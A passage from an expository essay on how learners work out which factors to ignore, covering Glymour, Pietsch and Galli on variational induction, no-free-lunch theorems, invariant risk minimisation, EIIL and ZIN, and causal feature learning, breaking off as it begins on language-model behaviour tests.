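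Glymour's own learner keeps the claim, "normally $X$", fixed and revises the conditions. At each stage $n$, it uses all the cases so far to choose a condition $A_n$, and predicts for the next case either "if $A_n$, then $X$" or "if $A_n$, then not $X$". For example, let $X$ be that a bird flies. The learner begins with no condition and is right about a sparrow. It is then wrong about a penguin, so it adds the condition that the bird is not a penguin. It is right about a gull but wrong about a pigeon with a broken wing, so it adds that the wings must be intact. The learner verifies "normally, birds fly" for an endless sequence of birds if, from some bird onwards, it always predicts flight under its current condition and is never wrong again.

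This is called learning in the limit. Glymour uses this standard because nothing stricter is possible for general claims. A method that gave an answer only when the evidence guaranteed it could never decide between "all ravens are black" and its negation, because the next raven might be white. On his reading, Earman and colleagues are right that no finite set of observations settles what normally happens, but it does not follow that nobody can learn it.

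A learner in the limit can never determine whether it has made its last mistake. This is a serious problem for a hospital that must decide whether to rely on a model next year, though it matters little in an idealised science with unlimited time.

A learner could also cheat by adding stricter conditions after each failure, until hardly any bird meets them. "If $A_n$, then $X$" counts as correct whenever $A_n$ is false, so the learner would stop making mistakes by no longer predicting anything of interest. Glymour admits that his definitions allow this, but replies that we would rightly doubt the seriousness of such a learner, and that scientists have ways of detecting fakes. He also notes that the interest of a claim depends on how often its conditions hold. One could therefore add a penalty for rare conditions, though somebody would have to decide how large it should be.

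Glymour's learner must start with a set of possible hypotheses, a way of choosing conditions from the data, and the ability to tell in each case whether the condition and $X$ are true. It can state conditions only in terms it already has. In the Thai eye clinics, a learner whose records did not include lighting could not have made good lighting part of $A_n$, no matter how many photographs it failed on.

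### Variational induction

The philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch has a more concrete proposal, which he calls variational induction. He thinks machine learning already carries it out approximately. It descends from methods that John Stuart Mill set out in 1843. In variational induction, the variety of the cases matters more than their number, because a learner finds out which factors are relevant by seeing what happens when circumstances change. Many people instead think of induction as counting, so that each further black raven makes it more likely that all ravens are black.

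Galli (2023), in *Causal Inference from Big Data?*, quotes Pietsch's definitions. Both concern a circumstance $A$, a phenomenon $C$ and a background $B$ in which $A$ and $C$ occur:

- $A$ is causally relevant to $C$ relative to $B$ if and only if $C$ would not have occurred without $A$.
- $A$ is causally irrelevant to $C$ relative to $B$ if and only if $C$ would still have occurred without $A$.

Nobody can observe what would have happened, so the learner compares two actual cases that share the background $B$. Both $A$ and $C$ are present in the first case. If both are absent in the second, $A$ is relevant by the method of difference. If $A$ is absent in the second but $C$ is still present, $A$ is irrelevant by what Pietsch calls the strict method of agreement.

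Both inferences are valid only if the background guarantees homogeneity, meaning that no other relevant factor differs between the cases. (Factors through which $A$ produces $C$ may differ, and so may their effects, much as Schurz makes an exception for reaction times when comparing drunk and sober drivers.) Pietsch's example in *Words as Difference Makers* is a room with several light switches. To find out which switch controls which light, you flip one at a time and leave the others alone. You can ignore the switch on the oven because you already know it doesn't affect the ceiling lights. Pietsch remarks that we "fortunately" tend to have robust intuitions about which circumstances might be relevant.

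A machine would need to acquire those intuitions. According to Galli, the method is reliable only if somebody knows all the variables that might be relevant and the data cover all the relevant combinations of their values. Pietsch accepts that these assumptions come from outside the data, but denies that the learner also needs assumptions about how the variables affect one another.

The second condition is very hard to meet. Suppose that 20 other factors might matter, and that each is either present or absent. They can combine in $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ ways, and each combination is a separate background in which $A$ might or might not matter. If each factor is present half the time, independently of the others, then 1,024 cases with $A$ and 1,024 without it form 1,048,576 pairs, of which, on average, one will match on all 20 factors. That pair gives the learner a clean comparison, but only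 for one of the million or so backgrounds. Prior knowledge of which factors to ignore can greatly reduce the data needed. If somebody who understands the subject can rule out ten of the factors, only 1,024 backgrounds are left, and the same cases yield about a thousand matching pairs.

### The street and the raincoat

In *Big Data and Causation*, his 2026 reply to Galli, Pietsch imagines an observer from another planet who knows nothing about weather or clothes. The observer watches a street and a woman called Anna, but only at times when she is outdoors. The street is wet and Anna wears her raincoat whenever it rains, and only then. The observer may well conclude that Anna's raincoat makes the street wet, and will abandon this idea only after discovering that she never wears the coat indoors, even when it rains.

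| | Rain | Anna | Raincoat | Street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | yes | outdoors | on | wet |
| Case 2 | no | outdoors | off | dry |
| Case 3 | yes | indoors | off | wet |

In cases 1 and 2, rain and the raincoat change together, so more data like this can't separate their effects. In case 3, the coat is off and the street is still wet, so the coat seems irrelevant.

But two things changed between case 1 and case 3, because Anna also went indoors. The comparison is fair only if her whereabouts have no effect on the street. We know they have none, but the visitor does not, and all three cases fit the theory that the street is wet whenever Anna either wears her raincoat or stays indoors. To refute that theory, the visitor has to see a dry street on a dry day when Anna is indoors. Each new comparison depends on an assumption about what else can be ignored, which the visitor can test only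 with a further comparison.

### Galli's objections and Pietsch's reply

Galli argues that missing data is not the only problem. She finds that even a learner that has seen every combination the true causal structure could produce, without errors or coincidences, cannot identify that structure. Cases 1 and 2 above have the form of one of her examples, which fits six different causal structures. In one of them, a single factor causes the other two, as rain does here. In others, the factor corresponding to the raincoat is a cause. The method also cannot tell causes from effects. Pietsch can add the rule that causes come first, but this does not help with a survey that records everything at once.

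She also finds a hidden assumption that the learner already knows how the variables affect one another, which is knowledge Pietsch said it could do without. When the learner tests the effect of rain, the background is homogeneous only if the raincoat is allowed to change along with the rain, on the grounds that rain causes people to put on raincoats.

Her other main example involves two causes of one event, and Pietsch illustrates it with an old puzzle. A desert traveller has two enemies. One poisons his water and the other makes a hole in the bottle, and he dies of thirst before he can drink the poison. Either the hole or the poison alone would have killed him, and he would have survived with neither. Given the poison, the hole made no difference to whether he died, so it counts as irrelevant under the strict method of agreement, even though it caused his death.

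Pietsch accepts that different causal structures may fit the same data, but replies that they have the same implications for what makes a difference relative to the given background, and therefore for what a learner can predict or bring about there. Learning more requires widening the background, for example by recording whether the traveller drank the water and adding an antidote to the bottle in some cases. To find out which of several colliding billiard balls moves the others, one can put an obstacle between two of them, or strike the last ball with a cue and see that the earlier ones stay still. Galli had objected that extra variables also allow new rival structures. Pietsch agrees that some ambiguity always remains, but thinks it never affects what makes a difference relative to the background.

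Pietsch accepts three controversial assumptions to make this work. The first is that no causal claim is true without reference to a background. The second is that rival causal structures count as different only if they disagree about what makes a difference. The third is that a single exception disproves a claim of relevance or irrelevance for that background. Under this last assumption, one wrongly labelled X-ray could overturn a correct conclusion, although he elsewhere allows for probabilities.

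Pietsch acknowledges that the first assumption has an odd consequence. As long as Anna is always outdoors, her raincoat and the wet street count as causally relevant to each other. If somebody persuaded her to wear the coat on a sunny day, the street would stay dry, but Pietsch can say that this person has changed the background. The experimenter who nails down Woodward's barometer dial changes the background deliberately, to break the usual link between the reading and the air pressure. People who ask whether a treatment works usually want to know what would happen after such a change.

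Galli makes this point with cancer research. Suppose an algorithm finds three chemical pathways that are overactive in tumours that respond badly to chemotherapy. Doctors can use the pathways to predict which patients will do badly. But one pathway may drive the tumour's growth while the others are side effects of it, so a drug that blocked only the side effects would achieve nothing. Researchers cannot tell which is which from the data and must do experiments to find out. Pietsch agrees that a model which has found only a good stand-in for a cause may be fit for prediction but useless for intervention. But he maintains that observation alone can in principle reveal causes, though he concedes that homogeneity is then much harder to establish than in an experiment.

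Galli is more convincing about intervention, while Pietsch reasonably defends prediction within a background that the learner has already sampled. But judging relevance includes judging unfamiliar situations, which are backgrounds in which the learner has made no comparisons. Pietsch's framework has no criterion for when a conclusion from one background carries over to another. Spelda and Stritecky leave that inference to the humans who deploy a model.

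### Do language models learn what makes a difference?

*Words as Difference Makers* applies variational induction to large language models. Such a model trains by predicting hidden words in an enormous amount of text. Its weights are adjustable numbers that determine how much each part of the input counts. They start small and random, so at first every word matters about equally. The model has to learn which words are difference-makers, meaning that changing them changes what comes next, and which are indifference-makers.

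Pietsch gives an example of four sentences in which a model must predict the last word. The first states that the English word "dog" translates to the German "Hund", and the second replaces "word" with "token". The third is about French instead of German and ends with "chien", and the fourth is about cats and ends with "Katze". A model that ignores "German" or "dog" will get at least one sentence wrong, and a model that treats the change from "word" to "token" as important will also do worse. Training that reduces error therefore pushes the model towards ignoring the right factors, if the text contains the necessary contrasts. If the only examples were an English *word* "dog" with a German translation and an English *token* "cat" with a French one, three things would have changed at once, and the examples would not show which of them mattered.

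Pietsch cites two practices as evidence that variety matters more than repetition: OpenAI chose text from as many domains as possible to train GPT-2, an early language model, and developers routinely delete duplicate sentences. This evidence is suggestive but not strong, because deleting duplicates would help almost any learner by saving time on sentences it has already seen.

He also argues that training protects a model from false clues, again using the raincoats as his example. Suppose rain always makes the street wet, while people's raincoats match the state of the street only 95% of the time. A model that predicts from the rain is always right, so it should learn to ignore the raincoats. This is correct if the model has a perfect record of the rain. But suppose it rains on half of all days, the weather record is wrong 10% of the time, and the raincoats fail to match the street 5% of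 the time, with the two kinds of error independent. When the record and the raincoats disagree, the raincoats are correct about twice as often as the record, so a model that minimises its errors will predict from the raincoats. An X-ray is also an imperfect record of the state of someone's lungs, so hooks at the edge of the image can improve a model's predictions for as long as they are correlated with the disease.

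Pietsch relies on homogeneity to make the comparisons fair. In a language model, he takes homogeneity to be the assumption that the text so far determines what comes next. He thinks the models' success justifies that assumption afterwards.

Exact matching cannot ensure that other things are equal. GPT-2 had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and could take in 1,024 of them at a time, so the number of possible inputs has more than 4,800 digits. Even the largest collection of text will seldom contain two long passages that differ in only one word. Pietsch answers that models represent words as lists of numbers, and that words with similar meanings have similar lists, so "My mom purchased a car" and "his aunt bought a VW Passat" can serve as near-matches. But this treats the difference between a mother and an aunt as unimportant, which is itself a judgement of relevance. The model learns that judgement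 from the same text, and at the same time, as it learns what makes a difference.

This need not be a vicious circle, since people also seem to learn what to hold fixed and what to vary by going back and forth between the two. Text has another advantage over a table of measurements, because it contains the results of comparisons people have made. The visitor from another planet had to catch Anna indoors on a dry day to learn that clothes do not affect the weather, but a language model can read it. A model might acquire something like our intuitions about oven switches this way, without anyone listing the relevant variables for it.

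Pietsch's conclusion that the structure in the text matches the structure of the world still depends on people choosing adequate training text, because a model's probabilities approach the frequencies in that text. A model trained only on Roman authors would learn that bad air makes the difference to malaria, and adding more Roman authors would not correct the error. Developers also mix the sources and decide how much text the model can process at once, and users have to include whatever is relevant in their questions.

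For everyday subjects that many people have described from many angles, varied text probably does secure enough homogeneity without anyone checking the individual comparisons. We would need to measure how reliably current models benefit from this. For a new scanner, or a clinic whose habits nobody has written about, the text may not contain the contrast that matters. Past success is then a poor guide, since the visitor who had only ever seen Anna outdoors could also have predicted the state of the street perfectly from her raincoat.

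## Can a learner work out what to ignore without being told which situations to compare?

The visitor who saw Anna only outdoors lacked the contrast that would have settled whether the raincoat mattered. A learner can have the contrast in its data and still be unable to find it. Suppose a company collects X-rays from ten hospitals, shuffles them into one file and deletes the column recording each image's source. Hooks at the edges of the images may correlate with pneumonia at some hospitals and not at others. The file contains all the cases that would reveal this, but nothing in it marks which ones to compare.

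The learner might still recover the groups if it makes some assumption about how the data arose. Any learner needs assumptions to learn at all.

### No free lunch

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain why with an example. Each morning for three days, you guess whether your oatmeal will be tasty, based only on the mornings before. The three days can turn out in eight ways, and there are 128 complete methods of guessing. Each method makes no mistakes in one of the eight histories, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. Averaged over the histories, every method is right half the time, including always guessing the opposite of what happened the day before.

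David Wolpert proved the general result in the 1990s. Take a yes-or-no outcome, and let $f^*$ be the true rule that gives the outcome for every possible input. A method $A$ sees a training sample $S$ that leaves some inputs out, and it picks a rule $A(S)$. Write $L_{\bar S}$ for the share of the unseen inputs that this rule gets wrong. If every possible $f^*$ is equally likely (the uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}$), then for every method $A$

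$$\mathbb{E}_{f^* \sim\, \mathcal{U}}\big[L_{\bar S}(A(S))\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Averaged over all possible worlds, no learner beats another on cases it has not seen, and none beats random guessing. Engineers usually choose between candidate models by keeping the one that does best on held-back data. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, shows it follows that always keeping the worst one would work just as well when averaged over all possible problems.

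This result is limited because it treats all rules as equally likely. Under that assumption, the cases you have seen carry no information about the ones you haven't, so nobody can learn. Sterkenburg and Grünwald see no reason to think our world is like that, and Wolpert agrees that the uniform average is a mathematical tool and not a description of reality. A weaker result holds without the assumption. Any method that uses only data does badly in some situation where another method does well, so every such method has a built-in bias towards some kinds of world.

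A person may not have to supply a new assumption for each problem. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, argue that one broad assumption helps with many problems: simple patterns are more likely than complicated ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces the data. Among all strings of a given length, at most one in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more, so a world picked at random would almost never contain a pattern worth learning. Real datasets compress far better than that. The team also rearranged tables about airline delays and advertisement clicks into images, and networks designed for photographs still found much of the structure. The preference for simple worlds is still an assumption, which was Wolpert's objection to earlier arguments of this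 type, but it is a reasonable one because it fits so many real datasets.

A preference for simplicity doesn't tell a learner which features to trust. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) imagine a network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training pictures stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so the network classifies green pictures as cows and fails on a cow at the beach. A patch of green is a much simpler pattern than the shape of a cow, so a preference for simplicity can push a learner towards the feature it ought to ignore.

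### Two worlds with the same data

An invariant feature is an input whose relation to the outcome stays the same across environments. A spurious feature predicts the outcome in the training data but not under other background conditions. A small example, simplified from one in *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022), shows how hard it can be to tell them apart.

Two hospitals, North and South, each contribute 5,000 patients, half of them ill. Each record has two yes-or-no features, A and B. In the combined file each feature matches the diagnosis 80% of the time. There are two ways this could have come about:

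- In world 1, A matches 80% of the time at both hospitals, while B matches 90% of the time at North and 70% at South.
- In world 2, B matches 80% of the time at both hospitals, while A matches 90% of the time at North and 70% at South.

Suppose that A and B match independently of each other within each hospital. In world 1, both features match for 72% of patients at North (0.8 × 0.9) and 56% at South (0.8 × 0.7), which averages to 64%. The same arithmetic gives averages of 16% for A alone, 16% for B alone and 4% for neither. World 2 has the same four averages.

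| | Whole file | North in world 1 | North in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both match | 6,400 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| Only A matches | 1,600 | 400 | 900 |
| Only B matches | 1,600 | 900 | 400 |
| Neither matches | 400 | 100 | 100 |

No method can identify the safe feature from the whole file alone, however many patients it contains. The file can be split into the hospitals of world 1 or those of world 2, and nothing in the data shows which split is correct. The choice matters at a third hospital where the unstable feature matches only 10% of the time. A model that relies on that feature scores 10% there, and a model that relies on the other scores 80%.

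With the hospital column restored, the problem is almost trivial. The learner computes how often each feature matches at each hospital. One feature matches 80% of the time at both, while the other matches 90% of the time at one and 70% at the other. With 5,000 patients per hospital, chance would practically never produce a 20-point gap. A radiologist might not need the column if B turned out to be a hook at the edge of the image, but she would be using knowledge about hooks that the file does not contain.

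### Looking for what stays the same

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned this comparison into a general method called invariant causal prediction. For every possible set of input variables, the method tests whether the relation between those variables and the outcome is the same in all the environments, and rejects the set if the differences are too large to be chance. It then reports only the variables that appear in every remaining set.

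The reasoning behind this is causal. If the environments differ in all sorts of ways, but none of the differences acts directly on the outcome, then the outcome will depend on its direct causes in the same way everywhere. Call the set of direct causes $S^*$ and the reported set $\hat S$. If each test wrongly rejects a true relation with probability at most $\alpha$, then $S^*$ itself survives with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Whatever is common to all the survivors must then lie inside $S^*$, so

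$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

Nobody has to know what changed between the environments or which variables it affected. One of the team's examples comes from yeast. One gene's activity varied more in cells where experimenters had knocked out some other gene than in untouched cells. Once the researchers accounted for the activity of a particular second gene, the difference was no longer significant, so that second gene is a candidate cause of the first gene's activity.

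The guarantee makes the method cautious. With data from only one environment, it reports no causes. In 100 simulated set-ups, it kept its rate of false reports to about 5%, while every other method reached 40% or more in some set-ups. But it was the best at recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 set-ups, and one other method was the best in 54.

The method is so cautious that it reports no features for our two hospitals in world 1. The set containing only A passes the test, while the set containing only B and the set containing both features fail. The empty set also passes, because half the patients at each hospital are ill, so the outcome looks the same at both even if one ignores every feature. The method reports only features that belong to every passing set, and the empty set has none. It would report A if, say, A were rarer at South and illness were rarer there as a result.

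A person who wanted a prediction would take the surviving set that predicts best, which is A. That gives up the guarantee, since a set can survive by luck. The method is also hard to use with many variables, because the number of sets doubles with each one, and 30 variables make over a billion sets. Images pose a further problem, because no single pixel in a photograph of a cow is a cause of anything.

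### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a method that would work on pixels. They object to the way researchers usually shuffle their data before dividing them into training and test sets, so that the two sets will resemble each other. MNIST, a famous collection of handwritten digits, mixes samples from many different writers in this way. Shuffling destroys the record of how the data change from one source to another, and a learner needs that record to tell stable patterns from accidental ones.

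Their method, invariant risk minimisation, keeps the environments separate. It splits the model into two parts. A representation $\Phi$ turns the raw input into some summary, and a classifier $w$ turns the summary into a prediction. With $R^e$ for the error in environment $e$, the aim is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{for every } e.$$

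The sum rewards accuracy. The constraint requires that the same classifier be the best possible one in every environment, given the summary. A summary that includes the green background fails this requirement, because the best way to use "green" differs between a country where 90% of cows stand in pastures and one where 80% do.

Solving this exactly is too hard, since checking the constraint means solving another search problem for each environment. So the team replaced the constraint with a penalty:

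$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2.$$

All of the model's scores are multiplied by a number $w$, which is set to 1. The penalty measures how fast the error in each environment would change if $w$ changed slightly. A model that relied on B in world 1 would be underconfident at North, where B is right 90% of the time, and overconfident at South. Raising $w$ would reduce the error at North and lowering it would reduce the error at South, so no single value minimizes the error in both and the penalty stays above zero. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts against accuracy.

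The best-known test used coloured digits. The team labelled the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that a digit's shape predicted its label only 75% of the time. They coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. An ordinary model learned to rely on colour and scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test. Invariant risk minimisation scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test. A model trained on grey digits scored 73.0%.

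This is an impressive recovery from only two environments. But the proof behind the method covers only linear models, and for inputs with $d$ dimensions and a summary that keeps $r$ of them, it requires more than $d - r + d/r$ environments. With 100 dimensions and a summary of ten, that is more than 100 environments. Arjovsky and colleagues call this result pessimistic and report that they could not find a similar proof for neural networks.

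### What happened to the method

In 2020, Elan Rosenfeld, Pradeep Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski proved that even in a linear setting, invariant risk minimization can rely on spurious features unless there are more training environments than dimensions of spurious features. For non-linear models, they constructed solutions that nearly satisfy the method's objective in training but behave like a model trained the ordinary way once the test data differ enough from the training data, which is the situation the method is meant to handle.

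Other researchers found that invariant risk minimisation can fail even on coloured digits, the task used to introduce it. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tested it with a different colouring scheme and two different ways of dividing the data into environments. It did no better than ordinary training in either case, although a model given only grey digits solved the task perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) attributes failures to the penalty used in place of the original constraint. The failures were clearest in a version of the task where colour was the stable feature and shape the unstable one.

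In 2020 Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of the four people who devised the method, released DomainBed, a shared test for methods of this family on seven image collections. When they tuned everything with equal care, ordinary training on the pooled data did about as well as any of the specialised methods. They also pointed out that somebody has to choose these methods' settings, such as $\lambda$, without using data from the new environment, so a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing them.

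Lin and colleagues attribute the poor results in large networks partly to overfitting. A network that has memorised all its training cases makes no errors in any environment, so the penalty disappears whichever features the network relies on. Another possible reason is that ordinary training is often good enough. Arjovsky and colleagues had noted that when people label pictures by looking at them, the relation between picture and label is likely to be stable everywhere. Invariance should matter more when the label comes from another source, such as when the input is an X-ray and the label is a biopsy result.

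The critics showed that a particular penalty is a poor way to use the hospital column when there are thousands of features and few hospitals. This does not affect the two-hospital example, where the column is clearly enough to answer the question.

Kungurtsev, Christov Moore and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly, in *"Cause" is Mechanistic Narrative within Scientific Domains*, that nobody can get causal conclusions from data without substantial prior assumptions, and that researchers in causal machine learning present theirs as axioms instead of defending them. They looked for a study that had learned a causal diagram from real data and passed all of its own statistical tests, but found none. This criticism applies less strongly to invariant prediction, which doesn't need a complete diagram, but does assume that nothing that differs between the environments acts directly on the outcome.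 If South had adopted a looser definition of pneumonia, for example, the relation between illness and every feature would shift, including the features a doctor ought to use.

### Can the learner draw the boundaries itself?

Many datasets have nothing like a hospital column, so researchers tried to have the learner reconstruct one. Elliot Creager, Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and Richard Zemel proposed the best-known method, environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), in 2021. It starts by training an ordinary model, which is expected to pick up the spurious feature. It then searches for the split of the data that makes this model's predictions least stable, so that they do well in one part and badly in the other. Finally, it applies an invariance method, treating the two parts as environments.

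This would work for the cows and camels. The ordinary model relies on green, so the method puts cows on grass and camels on sand in one group, and cows on sand and camels on grass in another. Green indicates a cow in the first group but a camel in the second, so the invariance step drops it.

Lin and colleagues tested a case in which, according to the two-worlds example, this must go wrong. They took the coloured digits, in which shape is stable and matches the label 75% of the time, while colour is unstable and matches it 85% of the time on average. They then built a second dataset in which colour is stable at 85% and shape is unstable, averaging 75%. When each dataset's environments are pooled, the two datasets have the same frequencies of shape, colour and label. The table gives the accuracy for each dataset in a new environment, where the unstable feature matches the label only 10% of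 the time. "Learning from failures" is another method that works without environments, by giving extra weight to the cases that a simple first model gets wrong.

| Method | Sees the environments? | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from failures | no | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

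On the original digits, EIIL did as well as the method that had the true environments, but its performance collapsed on the twin. It had the same information both times, so it discarded colour both times because the ordinary model relied on it. Only the method with labelled environments passed both tests.

Lin and colleagues then proved that no refinement can fix this. For any pooled distribution of inputs and outcomes in which the spurious features carry some information about the outcome, there is a different process that generates exactly the same distribution but has different invariant features. A method that uses only inputs and outcomes will therefore be wrong about one of the two processes. EIIL is still useful when ordinary models learn the spurious feature first, as they often do and as they did with the grass, because discarding the feature they rely on most is then a good rule.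 But someone has to judge whether this is the case, because the data cannot confirm it.

### Clocks, maps and varied data

The same team asked how much extra information would be enough. Their method, ZIN, uses an additional variable $Z$ that comes with each case, such as the time or place of recording. ZIN learns to divide the cases into environments using $Z$ alone. It searches for the division that makes the current model's features appear least stable, while training the model to use features that stay stable under any such division.

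Under some technical assumptions, this method finds the invariant features if two conditions hold, and it fails if either is missing. First, $Z$ must add no information about the outcome once the invariant features are known. In symbols, $H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v)$ for every division $\rho$, where $X_v$ stands for the invariant features, $Y$ for the outcome, and $H$ for the remaining uncertainty about the outcome. Second, each spurious feature's relation to the outcome must change under at least one division based on $Z$.

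The first condition is why the learner can't use the outcome to form the groups. If it put the patients for whom A matches the outcome in one group and the rest in another, A would always be right in the first group and never in the second. Grouping cases this way can make any feature look unstable. EIIL breaks this condition because it can assign each case to any group and uses the outcome to do so.

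Simple records, such as the time or place of each case, can sometimes help a learner work out what to ignore. In a simulation, the spurious feature matched the outcome 99.9% of the time in the first half of a period and 70% in the second, while the invariant one matched it 90% of the time throughout. Given only the time of each case, ZIN scored 85.4% in the worst of four new environments. Invariant risk minimisation, given the true boundary between the two halves, scored 85.5%, ordinary training 57.3% and EIIL 16.8%. In a test on satellite data, models learned to recognise types of land cover outside Africa and were then tested in Africa. Ordinary training was right 58.3% of the time, and ZIN, given latitude and longitude, was right 66.1% of the time.

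A camera or a hospital computer records the time and place automatically, so in such cases a clock can replace the person who labels the environments, though someone must still judge whether the clock is suitable. In the satellite test, climate measurements worked less well than location (62.5%). The team's explanation is that climate is directly informative about land cover, which violates the first condition. Peters and colleagues show that splitting the data by something that precedes the outcome in time, and so cannot be an effect of it, preserves their guarantee against false reports. But an early variable can still be a cause of the outcome. Suppose a new strain of pneumonia arrives in March and leaves fainter shadows on the lungs. The meaning of a shadow now changes with the date, so a method that divides cases by date may discard both the shadow and the hook.

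Some useful records also come from people. In one test, the task was to detect smiles in photographs of celebrities, and the researchers had arranged the training data so that smiling correlated with gender. ZIN did not receive the gender labels, but it did receive other annotations that people had chosen to record. With one, such as whether the person looked young, its worst-case accuracy was 47.6%, no better than ordinary training. With seven, it rose to 67.3%.

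Data from many places can help even when there are no such records. If we add a third hospital, East, to world 1, and B matches only 10% of the time there, B's average across the file falls to about 57%, while A stays at 80%. An ordinary model trained only on the pooled file, with no hospital column and no special method, will now follow A whenever the two disagree. Variety can thus partly replace labels, and Pietsch's variational induction also relies on variety to explain how language models learn from mixed text.

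The impossibility proof still applies, since the new file is equally compatible with a world in which B matches a steady 57% of the time and A varies around an average of 80%. But the learner is in a better position, because it now assumes that a feature that did well on average over many different settings will do well in the next one. That assumption becomes safer as the number of settings grows, provided that the next one is not unlike all of them. If every hospital in the file uses the same brand of scanner, adding more such hospitals does not show what another brand would change.

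### Experiments the learner makes itself

A learner that can act can create the contrast it needs instead of waiting for one to turn up. If A causes the outcome and B is only an effect of A, the learner can discover this by setting each at random, as Woodward's experimenter did with the barometer dial. Nobody has to tell the learner which cases to compare, because it created the groups itself.

An image, though, has far too many things to change. A black-and-white picture of ten by ten pixels has $2^{100}$ possible versions. Krzysztof Chalupka, Pietro Perona and Frederick Eberhardt found a way around this in *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2015). They aimed to sort all the images into a few classes such that swapping one image for another in the same class never changes the probability of some response, such as a neuron firing. The variable that records only the class, called a causal macrovariable,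 keeps everything about the image that matters to the response and discards the rest.

In their example, a horizontal bar in the picture makes the neuron more likely to fire. A vertical bar has no effect, but some hidden factor makes both vertical bars and firing more common, so the two go together. The method has three steps:

1. From passive observation, group the images by how likely the neuron is to fire when each appears. This gives four classes: no bars, a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, and both.
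2. Take one image from each class, present it deliberately, regardless of the hidden factor, and measure how often the neuron fires.
3. Merge the classes that give the same result. Vertical bars drop out, and two classes remain, with and without a horizontal bar.

Four experiments can replace $2^{100}$ because of a theorem proved in the paper. Except in rare cases where probabilities happen to coincide exactly, the causal classes are formed by merging observed classes, not splitting them, so one image can stand for its whole observed class. Of the methods in this section, this comes closest to a learner that works out for itself what to ignore. It needs no environments or list of relevant factors, and it would have quickly learned to ignore Anna's raincoat.

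It does need the power to intervene and a response to measure, and its conclusions hold for the background conditions in which the experiments took place. Diagnosis presents a further limit. Painting out the shadow or the hook on an X-ray would not cure anybody, since neither causes pneumonia, yet a doctor should rely on the shadow and ignore the hook. The useful experiment here changes how the image is made. Somebody could X-ray the same patient with and without the hook, and so show that the hook can be added or removed while the illness stays the same. A program that only receives files cannot run this experiment.

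### When keeping the irrelevant is better

All of these methods try to find the irrelevant factors and drop them. If the background conditions don't change, accurate prediction may require keeping irrelevant factors. *On the Necessity of Irrelevant Variables* (Helmbold and Long, 2012) considers 100,000 yes-or-no variables, of which only 1,000 are related to the outcome. Each of those 1,000 agrees with the outcome only 60% of the time (or disagrees 60% of the time, which is just as useful). The other 99,000 are coin flips. The learner gets 100 training examples, keeps the variables that agreed with the outcome often enough, and predicts by majority vote.

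With so few examples, a learner cannot tell with confidence whether any particular variable is relevant. A strict learner might keep only variables that matched the outcome in at least 70 of 100 examples. On average, about 25 relevant variables and 8 irrelevant ones pass, and their vote is wrong roughly 19% of the time. A lax learner that accepts 60 matches keeps about 540 relevant variables and 5,600 irrelevant ones. Nine-tenths of the variables it keeps are irrelevant, yet their vote is wrong only about 8% of the time.

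The reason is that coin flips largely cancel out, while weak clues add up. For a vote among $n$ variables, of which $k$ are relevant and right with probability $\tfrac12 + \gamma$, the chance of an error is at most

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{-2\gamma^2 k^2}{n}\right).$$

The error bound depends on the square of the number of relevant variables, but the total number of variables is not squared. Helmbold and Long also prove that this effect is not limited to one voting rule. As the relevant variables become weaker, more numerous and a smaller share of all the variables, a lax learner's error can go to zero. But any learner that keeps at least a fixed share $\lambda$ of its variables relevant, on average, has an error of at least about $\lambda/4$.

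So a model can predict very well without having worked out which factors matter. But this result holds only if the coin flips are independent of one another given the outcome. If thousands of irrelevant variables moved together, as they might when a hospital replaces its scanner, their combined effect would outweigh the real clues. A hook can also mislead a model much more than a coin flip can, because it carries real information about the outcome in the training data and can carry the opposite information elsewhere.

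Inspecting a successful model does not reliably show which factors matter. *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning* (Vowels, 2022) tested this on simulated data with a known causal structure, using random forests, neural networks and standard variable-importance scores. Variables that were strongly correlated with the outcome and essential to the causal system sometimes came out as unimportant. This happens because a cause adds nothing to a model's predictions once the model includes the intermediate step, in the same way that comparing only drivers with equal reaction times hides part of alcohol's effect.

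## How well do current AI models tell what matters from what does not?

Inspecting a model is an unreliable way to find out which factors affect its answers, so researchers also test its behavior. They add an irrelevant detail to a task to see whether the answer changes, or change a relevant one to see whether the answer stays the same. A model needs to pass both kinds of test, because a program that ignored everything would pass the first.

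Most of this research is on large language models. Their users describe tasks in ordinary words, often with many irrelevant details, and leave the model to work out what matters.

### Using what should be ignored

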